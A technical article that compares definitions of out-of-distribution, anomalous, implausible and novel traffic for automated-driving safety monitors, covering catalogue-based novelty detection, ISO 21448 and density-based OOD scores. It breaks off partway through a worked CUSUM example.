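# Out-of-distribution, anomalous, implausible and novel behaviour in automated driving safety

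## Unexpected traffic and the four words for it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. Its developers cannot foresee everything that other road users will do, so part of the safety work is to determine how a vehicle can detect unexpected traffic and how it should respond. Engineers call such traffic out-of-distribution, anomalous, implausible or novel, often without saying how the words differ. In 2026, Ishan Saxena, Dominik Grundt, Eike Möhlmann and Bernd Westphal of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed a separate meaning for each word and a rule that links the meaning to the vehicle's response.

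An automated car drives along a motorway and into a city. On the motorway, another car comes towards it in the same lane. The wrong-way driver's behaviour is anomalous because it breaks a norm, here the law on direction of travel. At a junction in the city, a police officer waves cars through a red light, which is novel if nobody considered such a case during development. A few streets later, the automated car's list of detected objects includes a car floating two metres above the road, which is implausible because it contradicts what people know about cars and gravity. Near the end of the trip, drivers merge from three lanes into one in a way that appears nowhere in the training data of the automated car's prediction software, so the merge is out-of-distribution for that software.

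Some of these labels could change while the traffic stayed the same. An officer overriding a traffic light would count as known if one engineer had written the case down. The unfamiliar kind of merge would stop being out-of-distribution if the developers recorded a few thousand examples and retrained the software on them. Each word therefore describes a relation between the traffic and something else, and defining the words mostly means specifying what that something else is.

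### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system takes over tasks that include steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling (UN News, June 2026). New United Nations rules require it to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but they are not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving the countries concerned six months to object to the draft regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do.

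The software usually works in three steps. Perception turns raw camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) signals into an object list, which gives the type, position and speed of each road user. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning then selects a path and speed for the vehicle itself, and low-level controllers convert the plan into steering and braking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the same chain into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and counts prediction as part of deciding. Both the understanding and deciding stages can use machine-learned models, which engineers fit to examples instead of programming rule by rule.

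Each step works on the output of the one before, so a surprise can enter at different steps. The floating car is probably a perception error, and a planner that uses the object list unchecked may brake hard unnecessarily. In the unfamiliar merge, perception may be flawless but the forecast of who gives way is wrong. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) also reports that several well-known lidar detectors can recognise only the classes of object in their training set, so they mislabel or miss any other kind.

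### Situations, scenarios and the operational design domain

A traffic situation is the road, the road users and their states at one moment. A traffic scenario is a sequence of situations over time. For example, a car overtaking a lorry is a scenario lasting several seconds, and the moment when the two are side by side is one situation within it.

The usage is not universal. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, found existing definitions of all three terms vague at best and sometimes contradictory. They argued for treating a scene as a snapshot, because with longer units it is hard or even impossible to say when a manoeuvre ends and the next scene begins. They reserved "situation" for what matters to the vehicle's next decision. For example, a cyclist on a physically separate lane beside the road is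 part of the situation if the automated vehicle is about to turn right across that lane, but may not be if the vehicle is going straight on. The DLR group's "traffic situation" is closer to what Ulbrich and colleagues call a scene.

They also point out that only a simulator can supply a complete and correct scene. On a real road, the vehicle has only a partial and uncertain description from its own point of view, so any automatic check for unexpected traffic runs on that description. If the object list contains a floating car, the traffic may be ordinary and the description wrong. The description can also omit things that matter. Ulbrich and colleagues observed that many implementations ignored measurements that fit no type of object the designers had in mind, although these measurements could be relevant to safety.

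The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions developers designed the system for, such as certain types of road, weather and traffic. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues add that the developers must have tested the vehicle rigorously in those conditions and shown that it can drive safely in them. The safety guarantees no longer apply outside the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues warn that in a complex environment it is not simple to tell when the vehicle has left it.

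A situation can be inside the ODD and still be outside what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues show this with a model that recognises traffic signs in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The developers may also have chosen the training settings that gave the best overall score but happened to leave a particular sign unlearned. All four events of the imagined trip could happen in good weather on roads within the ODD.

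### Monitors and what they compare traffic with

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system's inputs, outputs or surroundings while the system drives, and raises an alarm if a check fails. It repeatedly evaluates a condition on the latest sensor data or object list. For the floating car, the condition might be that the underside of every detected car lies within half a metre of the road surface, which an engineer can write in one line. Nobody can write an equally short condition for "resembles the training data", so a monitor for the unfamiliar merge has to rely on an estimate.

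The definitions rely largely on two reference points. One is a catalogue, a finite set of formal descriptions written by people, each covering many concrete traffic situations. For example, "the vehicle is in the right-hand lane and no other car is within sensor range" can be true at many speeds, places and dates. Saxena and colleagues want descriptions this broad so that traffic doesn't count as novel merely because it occurs on a different date. A traffic situation is novel when it matches no entry in the catalogue. The catalogue represents what the developers have considered, and anyone can read it to see which cases it includes.

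The other reference point is the training distribution, the probability distribution from which a model's training data are assumed to come. Roughly, it describes which kinds of traffic the recordings contain and in what proportions. Developers have only samples from this distribution, and they must infer from these whether a new input is of the same kind. They often assume that training, testing and real driving all share the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on open roads. Each model also has its own training distribution. A vehicle with separate models for detecting pedestrians and predicting lane changes has at least two, and a foggy morning may be out-of-distribution for the pedestrian detector alone.

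An event can be in a catalogue but missing from the training distribution, as when an expert has described a three-into-one merge that no recording contains. It can also be in the training distribution but missing from the catalogue, as when recordings contain hundreds of officers at junctions but no expert thought to describe one. Behaviour can be called anomalous only against a stated definition of normal behaviour, which may be statistical, legal or customary, and implausible only against a stated body of knowledge about the world, such as physics.

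An alarm alone does not determine what the vehicle should do. The vehicle can drive on and explain to its occupants or operator what it has detected. In a human takeover, a person in the vehicle or a remote driver starts driving. Under remote assistance, the system keeps driving while a distant person gives advice or approval. A minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) is an automatic manoeuvre, usually a stop, meant to bring the vehicle to a state of lower risk. The terms here are unsettled too. Many standards write "minimal" instead of "minimum", and the *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of a table in a UN technical regulation.

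The choice of response matters because the wrong one can itself be dangerous. If a car stops suddenly on a motorway for a phantom object, another vehicle may hit it from behind, but driving on towards a real wrong-way driver is even more dangerous. The DLR group proposes that a monitor should report which kind of unexpectedness it has found, so that the car can respond accordingly.

### Where the proposal comes from

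The distinction comes from a four-author extended abstract for the *International Workshop on Formal Requirements Engineering and Artificial Intelligence*, part of the 2026 NASA Formal Methods Symposium (NFM) at the University of Southern California. NFM's *Call for Papers* gives the symposium dates as 5–7 May 2026. The workshop covers ways to specify precisely what a system must do and to verify that it does so, which explains the proposal's emphasis on definitions that a computer can check.

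The proposal is an extended abstract, a modest form of publication. NFM asked for two to four pages, which the programme committee reviewed. It planned no formal proceedings, though longer versions of selected abstracts could later be submitted to a journal. Abstracts could simply state a perspective, as this one does. Its four-way classification has not yet been implemented or tested, in simulation or on a road.

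The same four researchers had tested a precursor of one part, a monitor for novelty alone, on a few two-lane highway situations in the driving simulator CARLA. They presented it at a workshop in Bologna in October 2025. That monitor had a different purpose. A modern vehicle's radar, lidar and cameras produce about five gigabytes of data per second, and Saxena and colleagues wanted to record only the stretches that showed something new, so that experts could study them and extend the ODD. If that monitor wrongly reports a novelty, the developers lose some disk space. A mistake is much more serious in a monitor that helps decide whether a car stops on a motorway, and the simulator runs don't indicate how often such mistakes would happen.

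### How other researchers use the words

Most of the words the DLR group defines were already used in the literature, with several meanings. Some researchers treat them as synonyms. VAND, a 2025 workshop at the leading computer vision conference CVPR, introduced its subject as anomaly detection, "also known as novelty or out-of-distribution detection". In driving research, Bogdoll and colleagues use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably. Hodge and colleagues instead use "out-of-distribution" as an umbrella term that covers the detection of novelties, outliers and anomalies, because a safety engineer needs to know about all of these to keep an autonomous system safe.

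Other researchers also distinguish between the terms, but differently from the DLR group. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, note that some studies use the terms interchangeably while others separate them. Their paper adopts four definitions from earlier work and illustrates them mainly with horses. The table lists these definitions beside the terms' meanings in automated driving.

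| Word | Hojjati and colleagues | Their example | Meaning in the four-way distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A sample from a distribution other than the normal one | A zebra among horses | Behaviour that departs from a stated definition of normal |
| Outlier | An improbable sample from the normal distribution | A Falabella, a very small breed of horse | Not a category |
| Novelty | A sample from a new region of a normal distribution that changes over time | A new breed of horse | Traffic that matches no entry in the catalogue |
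| Out-of-distribution | A sample that belongs to none of the classes in the training set | A flower, for a classifier of animals | Traffic that a given model's training distribution does not represent |
| Implausible | Not a category | None | Traffic that contradicts a stated body of knowledge |

The definitions classify the unfamiliar merge differently. Hojjati and colleagues would most naturally call it a novelty, because it is still ordinary merging but of a new kind, with no counterpart in the training data. In the DLR group's terms, that missing counterpart makes it out-of-distribution, and whether it is also novel depends on what the experts wrote in their catalogue. It is also out-of-distribution under the umbrella usage, but so is the wrong-way driver, so the label doesn't distinguish the two.

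By the definitions in the horse example, a wrong-way driver is an outlier if the distribution of normal traffic includes a few wrong-way drivers, and an anomaly if it includes none. An engineer cannot determine which distribution to assume by watching the road, however long. A legal norm avoids this problem because driving against the traffic is illegal however often it happens. The behaviour is therefore anomalous by that norm even on a slip road where drivers do it every week.

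Each of these usages is correct within its own field, but problems arise when an engineer carries a result from one to another. Bogdoll and colleagues compare 25 camera-based methods of anomaly detection, all of which look for unusual objects, unusual scenes or a general shift in the appearance of the images. They list none for unusual scenarios, which they rank as the hardest anomalies to detect. A high score for one of these methods is evidence that a vehicle can spot a strange object on the road ahead, but it is little evidence that the vehicle would recognise a strange merge, which takes several seconds to unfold and may involve only ordinary cars.

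## Novel behaviour and the catalogue of known situations

A runtime monitor can check traffic against a catalogue only if both the current situation and the entries have a form a computer can evaluate. The DLR group developed such a form for its 2025 novelty monitor.

### From an object list to a verdict

The definition starts with an object model, a vocabulary that the engineers fix in advance. Saxena and colleagues write it as OM = (C, T, Pred, Fun). C is a set of classes, such as Car and Lane, each with a finite list of attributes. T contains the basic types an attribute can have, such as a position. Pred contains the symbols for relations that may appear in a formula, such as "greater than", and Fun contains the symbols for functions, such as "the objects within sensor range".

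A concrete traffic situation, σ, is a function that takes an object and an attribute name from this vocabulary and returns the attribute's value at one moment. For example, σ(ego)(pos), the position of the automated vehicle (which engineers usually call "ego"), might be (1200, 1.8), in metres along and across the road.

A specification, S, is a set of logical formulae in the same vocabulary, such as "ego's sideways position lies between the borders of the right lane". The monitor inserts the values from σ into the formulae. If they are all true, σ satisfies S, written σ ⊨ S. Each specification describes a set of concrete situations, which is usually infinite because positions and distances vary continuously. One situation may satisfy several specifications.

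The catalogue, TC, is a finite set of specifications S₁ to Sₘ. The monitor applies one rule to it:

Mon(σ, TC) = known, if σ ⊨ S for at least one S in TC; novel, otherwise.

Under this rule, adding an entry can turn a novel situation into a known one but never the reverse. If experts discover that an entry covers too much, they have to rewrite or delete it, because adding another entry cannot narrow it. The rule also allows no degrees of novelty, so a situation that falls outside an entry by a centimetre is as novel as one that resembles nothing previously described.

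### Entries as pictures

Long formulae are hard to write and check, so the group draws its entries in Traffic Sequence Charts, a visual language for specifying traffic. A chart contains pictures called spatial views, each of which translates into a formula. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green car drawn to the left of a white one, which means that every part of the green car must have a smaller x-coordinate than any part of the white car. The size of the gap in the drawing has no meaning, so an engineer who wants to specify a distance adds a line labelled with a number. A "somewhere box" around an object means that the object can be anywhere inside the box. Saxena and colleagues also use "nowhere boxes", which forbid objects of a given class in the marked area.

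A full Traffic Sequence Chart describes traffic over time. One chart by Putze and colleagues uses three successive views to show a cyclist crossing the street from behind parked cars. In *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), a spatial view is true or false at a single moment, and a chart can require it to stay true throughout an interval. The novelty monitor uses only single views.

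### The two-lane highway

In the group's worked example, a data collection vehicle drives along a two-lane highway with an empty catalogue. There is no entry to satisfy, so every situation is novel and the vehicle records everything. After the first day, the experts look through the recordings and add three spatial views:

- S₁: the vehicle is in the left lane.
- S₂: the vehicle is in the right lane and no other car is in range.
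- S₃: another car is in the left lane, at least 50 metres behind the vehicle.

The formula for S₂ is short:

ego.pos.y > rL.yR ∧ ego.pos.y < rL.yL ∧ ego.inRange = ∅Car

The first two parts place the vehicle between the right and left borders of the right lane (rL), and the third requires the list of cars in sensor range to be empty. The published formula uses the borders of the left lane, although the picture and its caption show the right lane. This is apparently a mistake, and the version above corrects it.

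The researchers programmed monitors for the three views, connected them to the sensor values in the CARLA simulator and published plots of two runs. With the empty catalogue, the verdict is "novel" at every time step. With the three entries, it changes to "known" whenever the positions and distances satisfy one of them. A "novel" verdict starts the recording, which continues until the next "known" verdict.

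The definitions also settle cases beyond those in the plots. In each row of the table, the automated vehicle is in the right lane.

| Other road users | Empty catalogue | Three entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Novel | Known | Satisfies S₂ |
| A car 70 m behind in the left lane | Novel | Known | Satisfies S₃ |
| A car 30 m behind in the left lane | Novel | Novel | Too close for S₃, and S₂ allows no car in range |
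| A car 40 m ahead in the right lane | Novel | Novel | No entry describes a car ahead |
| A pedestrian standing in the lane ahead | Novel | Known | S₂ excludes only cars |

To deal with the car ahead, the experts would study the recording, draw a fourth view with a car in front and add it to the catalogue. They can then run the monitor on the same recording to confirm that the new entry covers it. Saxena and colleagues cite this automatic check as the reason their approach is effective. However, the check cannot show whether the entry is so broad that it also covers dangerous situations the experts never saw.

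The pedestrian is a more serious problem because the example's object model has only two classes, Lane and Car, so a person on the road cannot appear in σ. Cars in this model also have a position but no speed or direction of travel, so a wrong-way driver who has just passed in the left lane and is now 70 metres behind satisfies S₃ and counts as known.

Engineers can easily add pedestrians and speeds, but only because they have thought of them. The monitor can detect a new arrangement of the kinds of things they anticipated, but a kind of thing they did not anticipate may not appear in its input at all. A catch-all class for unidentified objects would help if perception assigned objects to it reliably and the experts excluded it from entries such as S₂.

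The researchers ran the demonstration only in the simulator, and they leave larger data sets, real roads and automotive hardware to future work.

They also leave sequences to future work, but a catalogue of individual moments cannot represent sequences even in principle. Suppose it has one entry for a car 60 metres behind in the left lane and another for a car 60 metres behind in the right lane. A car that stays 60 metres behind while swerving between the two lanes ten times in twenty seconds matches one entry or the other at nearly every moment. The monitor may raise brief alarms as the car crosses the line, but it cannot identify the swerving itself as new.

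### How detailed an entry should be

The definition leaves open how much each entry should cover. Suppose an expert wants to describe a car approaching from behind in the left lane, and writes the entry at two levels of detail:

- Broad: a car is in the left lane, between 50 and 100 metres behind.
- Narrow: a car is in the left lane, between 70 and 71 metres behind, travelling at 136 to 137 km/h while the automated vehicle travels at 100 to 101 km/h.

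A car closing at 36 km/h gets ten metres closer every second. It satisfies the broad entry for five seconds and the narrow one for a tenth of a second, so with only the narrow entry, almost the whole approach is novel. Covering 50 metres of distance and a 50 km/h range for each car's speed in steps of 1 metre and 1 km/h would take 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, entries. If an expert instead wrote the entry "the vehicle is on a road", nothing on any road would be novel, not even a pile-up straight ahead.

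How narrow a catalogue entry should be depends on how the classification of a situation as known or novel is used. If it is used to control recording, an entry is narrow enough when the experts have sufficient data on everything it covers. If the vehicle drives on because a situation is "known", the entry needs much stronger evidence, showing that the vehicle drives safely in all the situations the entry covers.

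Testers can only sample such an infinite set. Putze and colleagues study a closely related problem, in which software generates concrete scenarios for simulation from a formal description. They propose measures of how diverse a collection of such scenarios is, since many near-identical tests would leave most of the set unexamined. A situation therefore counts as "known" if somebody has described a set containing it, even if nobody has tested the vehicle in that situation or a similar one.

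### Novel to whom?

The catalogue ties novelty to what the developers have considered, but other researchers tie it to the system's own experience. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty for any artificial agent, meaning a system that receives observations and acts on them. A perceptual operator P, which covers sensors and signal processing, turns the world state w into an observation x = P(w), and the agent has access only to x. A separate record, E, contains all the world states the agent has met so far, whether or not it remembers them.

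This gives three places where something can be new. A state w is a *world novelty* if its dissimilarity to even the most similar state in E exceeds a threshold:

min over w′ in E of D(w′, w) > δ.

An *observation novelty* passes the same kind of test, with dissimilarity measured on observations. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent flags as new or cannot assign to any of its internal states. The DLR monitor's verdict corresponds to agent novelty, although it is based on a catalogue instead of a record of experience.

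Boult and colleagues name three kinds of mismatch between the world, the observation and the agent's verdict. A novelty is *imperceptible* if the world is new but the observation looks like earlier ones. It is *ignored* if the world or the observation is new and the agent does not flag it. It is *faux* if the world is not new but the observation is, or the agent flags novelty anyway, as when a transmission fault corrupts the image of a familiar street.

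They keep all this separate from harm, which they measure as regret: the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. Their example is a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left or right. They took an agent tuned to one version of this world and ran it in altered versions that were new to it. Within physical limits, changing gravity or the length of the pole didn't call for different actions, and the agent balanced the pole just as well even though its internal calculations still used the old values. It performed worse under a constant sideways force, which did call for different actions, and its performance fell further as the force grew.

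A police officer waving cars through a red light is not new to people, but it can still be a world novelty for a vehicle that has never encountered it. Whether the monitor detects it depends on the object model.

If the model contains cars, lanes and traffic lights but no people, the monitor cannot represent the officer. The situation then matches an entry such as "the vehicle is waiting at a red light" and is classified as known. Adding a Pedestrian class may not help, because the officer is then represented like anyone else standing in the junction, and an entry for a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting vehicle may match. The novelty is imperceptible, in the sense of Boult and colleagues, if perception describes the officer as an ordinary pedestrian. If perception does report a uniform or a gesture but no catalogue entry includes it, the novelty is ignored.

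For the officer to count as novel, the experts have to write the existing entries to exclude a person directing traffic. But an expert who does that has already considered the officer. The monitor detects this case most reliably when the entries are narrow for some other reason, for example because the red-light entry allows nobody on the carriageway.

An entry for the officer is also hard to write because a wave is a movement, and at a single moment it may look the same as a raised arm that means stop. A spatial view can use the gesture only if perception has interpreted several seconds of video and supplies the result as an attribute. Even a correct entry does not change how the vehicle drives. After the experts add it, the situation is known, but the vehicle may still wait at the red light while the officer waves. The regret might be a short delay, or something worse if the officer is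 clearing the way for an ambulance.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object to defining novelty by an agent's experience. They argue that two agents with different pasts never face the same novelty, so nobody can fairly compare how well each copes. They define novelty as a difference between two environments, either in how things behave or in how often particular starting conditions occur. On this view, the officer is novel if the town's police have just begun to direct traffic, regardless of what any vehicle has encountered before.

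The catalogue is a compromise between these positions. Two cars with the same catalogue and the same object list get the same verdict, even if one has driven for years and the other is new. But cars from manufacturers with different catalogues can get different verdicts on the same officer, and neither would be wrong. A "novel" verdict is therefore incomplete unless the catalogue is specified.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

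Safety engineers already distinguish between known and unknown scenarios. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise without any part failing, because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) summarises how the standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The goal is to make the unknown and hazardous area as small as possible.

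Developers evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For unknown scenarios, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they have to show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so adding a hundred harmless scenarios to the catalogue may reduce the danger very little.

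The standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A novelty monitor would fit into that process, since developers could find unknown scenarios in its recordings.

The DLR group's "novel" resembles the standard's "unknown", but the standard classifies scenarios, while the monitor checks single situations. A situation can also match a catalogue entry that omits the feature that makes the scenario dangerous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a lorry with plates of ice on its load. The sensors of a following car can observe the ice only to a limited extent, so the car may follow too closely. A catalogue entry such as "a lorry is 50 metres ahead" matches with or without the ice.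 If the developers never thought of ice, the scenario is unknown and hazardous, but the monitor classifies the situation as "known".

If an expert later adds an entry for ice, the scenario becomes known but remains hazardous until the engineers change how the car drives. The catalogue does not record whether a situation is hazardous, just as novelty in the framework of Boult and colleagues does not imply regret. "Known" could mean that the experts have seen a situation or that the vehicle can drive in it safely, and Saxena and colleagues use both meanings. They describe the catalogue as representing conditions already in the ODD, where the vehicle has proved safe, but for novelty detection they assume only that the experts have seen the situations and need no more recordings. A catalogue built on this weaker assumption is adequate for saving disk space, but it would be unsafe to use it as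 a list of conditions in which the vehicle may continue driving.

The two vocabularies cannot currently be translated exactly into each other. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues found that ISO 21448 does not define "hazardous behaviour", although its definition of a hazard depends on the term, and that its definition of a scenario relies on an undefined "situation". These gaps matter because a German regulation accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A revision of the standard had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

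### Alternatives to a written catalogue

Saxena and colleagues concede that their method needs experts' time for every entry, and experts are expensive. Software can generate the formulae from the drawings, but nobody has estimated how many views a city would need. There is also no method yet for arguing that a catalogue is complete. A learned novelty detector avoids the work of compiling a catalogue by learning from recordings what ordinary traffic looks like. It can work directly on video, so it does not need a class for every kind of object.

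However, engineers may not know what such a detector has learned. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) trained a model on video from the nuScenes driving data set to predict hidden parts of each clip in a compressed numerical form. They treated clips with large prediction errors as novel and therefore worth human review. They evaluated the method by average precision, which measures how consistently a ranking puts the right clips near the top. When the clips worth reviewing came mainly from other data sets and the routine ones from nuScenes, the method scored 0.89, where a random ranking would score about 0.50. When all clips came from nuScenes, the same model scored 0.29 against a chance level of 0.24.

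The model had mostly learned to tell the data sets apart, which differ in cameras and colours. A simple classifier trained with human labels on the same numerical descriptions reached 0.50, so the descriptions contained information about which clips deserved review that the novelty score did not reflect. The result comes from one model and one way of hiding parts of the clips, and Pavuluri and colleagues do not extend it to all learned detectors. It does show that a high score can mislead unless the test separates new behaviour from new cameras.

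A mistake in a catalogue is easier to find. Anyone who compares the published formula for S₂ with its picture can see that the lane is wrong, and correcting it means changing only a few characters. When the monitor reports "known", an engineer can look up which entry matched and why. A "novel" verdict is less informative because it means only that no entry matched, possibly for a different reason in each case. Both verdicts are also only as traceable as the perception software that supplies the object list, and that software usually contains learned models.

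Behaviour Forests produce readable records with much less expert labour. In *Behavior Forests*, Reis, Rigoll and Sax (2024) divide a signal such as the vehicle's speed into bands and give each band a symbol, so that a stretch of driving becomes a short string. The software stores these strings as paths in a tree, and a string that needs a new branch is a new behaviour. The vehicle records new behaviours and known ones that have occurred fewer than five times. The method needs no prior training, although experts have to choose the bands. Unlike the DLR monitor, it can handle sequences of varying length.

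Reis and colleagues tested it on synthetic speed data for 5,973 rides, replaying the whole set five times. The software recorded 697 behaviours in the first run and none in the fifth, and discarded 96.01% of the data overall. Replaying the same rides makes such a decline almost inevitable, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly new behaviours would become rare on real roads.

The vehicle test also used speed alone, so the software could detect that the automated car braked in an unusual pattern but not that a police officer was the reason. The main contrast Saxena and colleagues draw with this approach is that the catalogue can describe how several road users are positioned relative to one another.

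The two methods also differ in how a behaviour becomes known. In a Behaviour Forest, a behaviour becomes known through repetition alone, so a dangerous pattern that occurs often enough is no longer recorded, even if nobody has looked at the earlier recordings. With a catalogue, the same pattern stays novel until a person writes an entry for it, unless an existing entry happens to cover it.

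## Out-of-distribution behaviour and the training data

Whether traffic is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on a model's training data, not on an expert-written catalogue. Researchers use at least three tests for it.

### Three definitions that disagree

The DLR group's 2026 abstract describes OOD behaviour as behaviour outside the data used in training. Taken literally, this makes almost every new recording OOD, because two drives practically never produce exactly the same positions and speeds. It also covers all the recordings that developers hold back from training to test the model. The literal reading is at least precise. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training samples are unambiguously in-distribution. For anything else, somebody has to judge whether it is similar enough to them. The DLR group presumably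 means behaviour unlike the training data, which leaves open how to measure similarity.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a sample as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. By this definition, a new recording from the same roads, seasons and kinds of vehicle is in-distribution. However, a single sample doesn't show which distribution it came from. For example, a car driving at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane could have been recorded on almost any motorway.

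A third approach is to fit a probability model to the training data and treat an input as OOD if its density under the model is low. Density is probability per unit of whatever the engineers measure, so it is high where training examples are close together and low where they are sparse. A computer can evaluate it for a single situation while the vehicle is driving.

These definitions give different verdicts on quite simple cases:

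| Recording | Not used in training | From a different distribution | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic, filmed a day after the training drives under the same conditions | OOD | In-distribution | In-distribution |
| The one wrong-way driver in the training recordings | In-distribution | In-distribution | OOD |
| An empty straight road in a country where nobody collected training data | OOD | OOD | In-distribution |

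OOD in the four-way distinction is closest to Yang and colleagues' definition. But a monitor in a moving vehicle cannot determine where its input came from, so it has to compute a score such as density. The last two rows show how that score can conflict with the definition it is supposed to implement.

### Semantic and covariate shift

Yang and colleagues describe a data set by a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the correct label. In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while the set of possible labels stays the same. In a *semantic shift*, P(Y) changes too, typically because a new class appears.

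A model trained on dry roads might classify each nearby car as keeping its lane, moving left or moving right. On snow, drivers might leave longer gaps and take six seconds to change lanes instead of three. This is a covariate shift because the movements look different but are still lane changes, and the model may well classify them correctly. A driver who has missed an exit and reverses along the hard shoulder causes a semantic shift, because none of the three labels fits and any label the model outputs will be wrong.

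According to Yang and colleagues, work on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, where the model should make no prediction. Researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model still works. An automated vehicle needs protection against both. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. An input can also become OOD in ordinary traffic because of a fault inside the vehicle, and their examples include a camera that produces blurred images and a software module that reads a temperature in the wrong unit.

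The two categories fit trajectory prediction less well, because a trajectory model outputs future positions and has no list of classes to add to. For a covariate shift, Hodge and colleagues also require the relation between input and label to stay constant. Suppose three cars approach the end of their lanes at the same speeds and distances in two different towns. In one town drivers take turns, and in the other the car on the left always goes first. The same inputs then lead to different futures, so this is neither a covariate shift nor a new class. A monitor that examines only the inputs cannot detect this difference, which shows up only when the forecasts start to go wrong.

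### Why "low density" depends on the description

Most OOD detectors compute a score s(x) for each input and compare it with a threshold δ:

x is OOD if s(x) < δ, and in-distribution otherwise.

Density can serve as the score. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the headways in the training recordings, meaning the time between one car and the next passing the same point, follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The density at a headway h is

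p(h) = 1/(0.5 √(2π)) · exp(−(h − 1.8)² / (2 · 0.5²)).

An engineer sets δ so that 99% of the training headways pass. This gives δ ≈ 0.029, and the monitor accepts headways from 0.51 to 3.09 seconds. A tailgater at 0.4 seconds and a cautious driver at 3.2 seconds are both 1.4 seconds from the mean, so they have the same density, 0.016, and the monitor flags both.

Another engineer stores the same recordings as inverse headway, 1/h, which is the number of cars per second that would pass at that spacing. No information is lost, but the densities change. The interval from 0.39 to 0.41 seconds becomes 0.125 wide in inverse headway, while the interval from 3.19 to 3.21 seconds becomes only 0.002 wide. Each interval still contains the same share of drivers, so the density falls for the tailgaters and rises for the cautious drivers. The density at each point is multiplied by h², which is 0.16 for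 the tailgater and 10.24 for the cautious driver, so two densities that were equal now differ 64-fold.

The table also includes squared headway, a less natural choice but just as valid mathematically. In each row, the engineer sets a new threshold that accepts 99% of the training data.

| Description | Density at 0.4 s | Density at 3.2 s | Headways accepted | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
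| Headway | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.51 to 3.09 s | Both drivers |
| Inverse headway | 0.0025 | 0.162 | 0.63 to 3.56 s | The tailgater |
| Squared headway | 0.020 | 0.0025 | Up to 2.96 s | The cautious driver |

With squared headway, the monitor accepts even a car that is 0.1 seconds behind the one in front. More recordings would not show which row is right, because the example already assumes that the engineers know the curve exactly. Whether a density is low depends on both the recordings and the chosen description.

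For a single quantity, an engineer can avoid this problem by flagging the most extreme share of values instead of those with low density. About 0.26% of headways are shorter than 0.4 seconds, and this share is the same in all three descriptions. But a junction with ten cars takes dozens of numbers to describe, which have no common order from low to high in which to look for extremes. In a neural network, the description may also be a set of internal features that nobody deliberately chose.

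A ratio of two densities avoids this problem. When the engineer divides the density of an observation in unfamiliar traffic by its density in ordinary traffic, the factor h² cancels. But to use this ratio, someone has to specify what unfamiliar traffic looks like.

### Adding up prediction errors

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use such a ratio to monitor a trajectory model over time. Their signal, ε, is the prediction error, for example the average distance between the positions the model forecast for a car and those the car actually took. A single large error is weak evidence, since ordinary drivers also brake without warning. A run of them is stronger evidence, and a method called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", adds it up:

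S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(ε_t)/f(ε_t))), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here f is the density of errors in ordinary traffic and g is their density in OOD traffic. The sum S rises when an error is more typical of OOD traffic and falls when it is more typical of ordinary traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long uneventful drive does not delay the next alarm.

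Suppose ordinary errors centre on 1 metre and OOD errors on 2 metres, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The logarithm then simplifies to 4(ε − 1.5). With b = 5 and an unfamiliar merge that begins at step 4, the calculation might run like this:

| Step | Error (m) | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0 |
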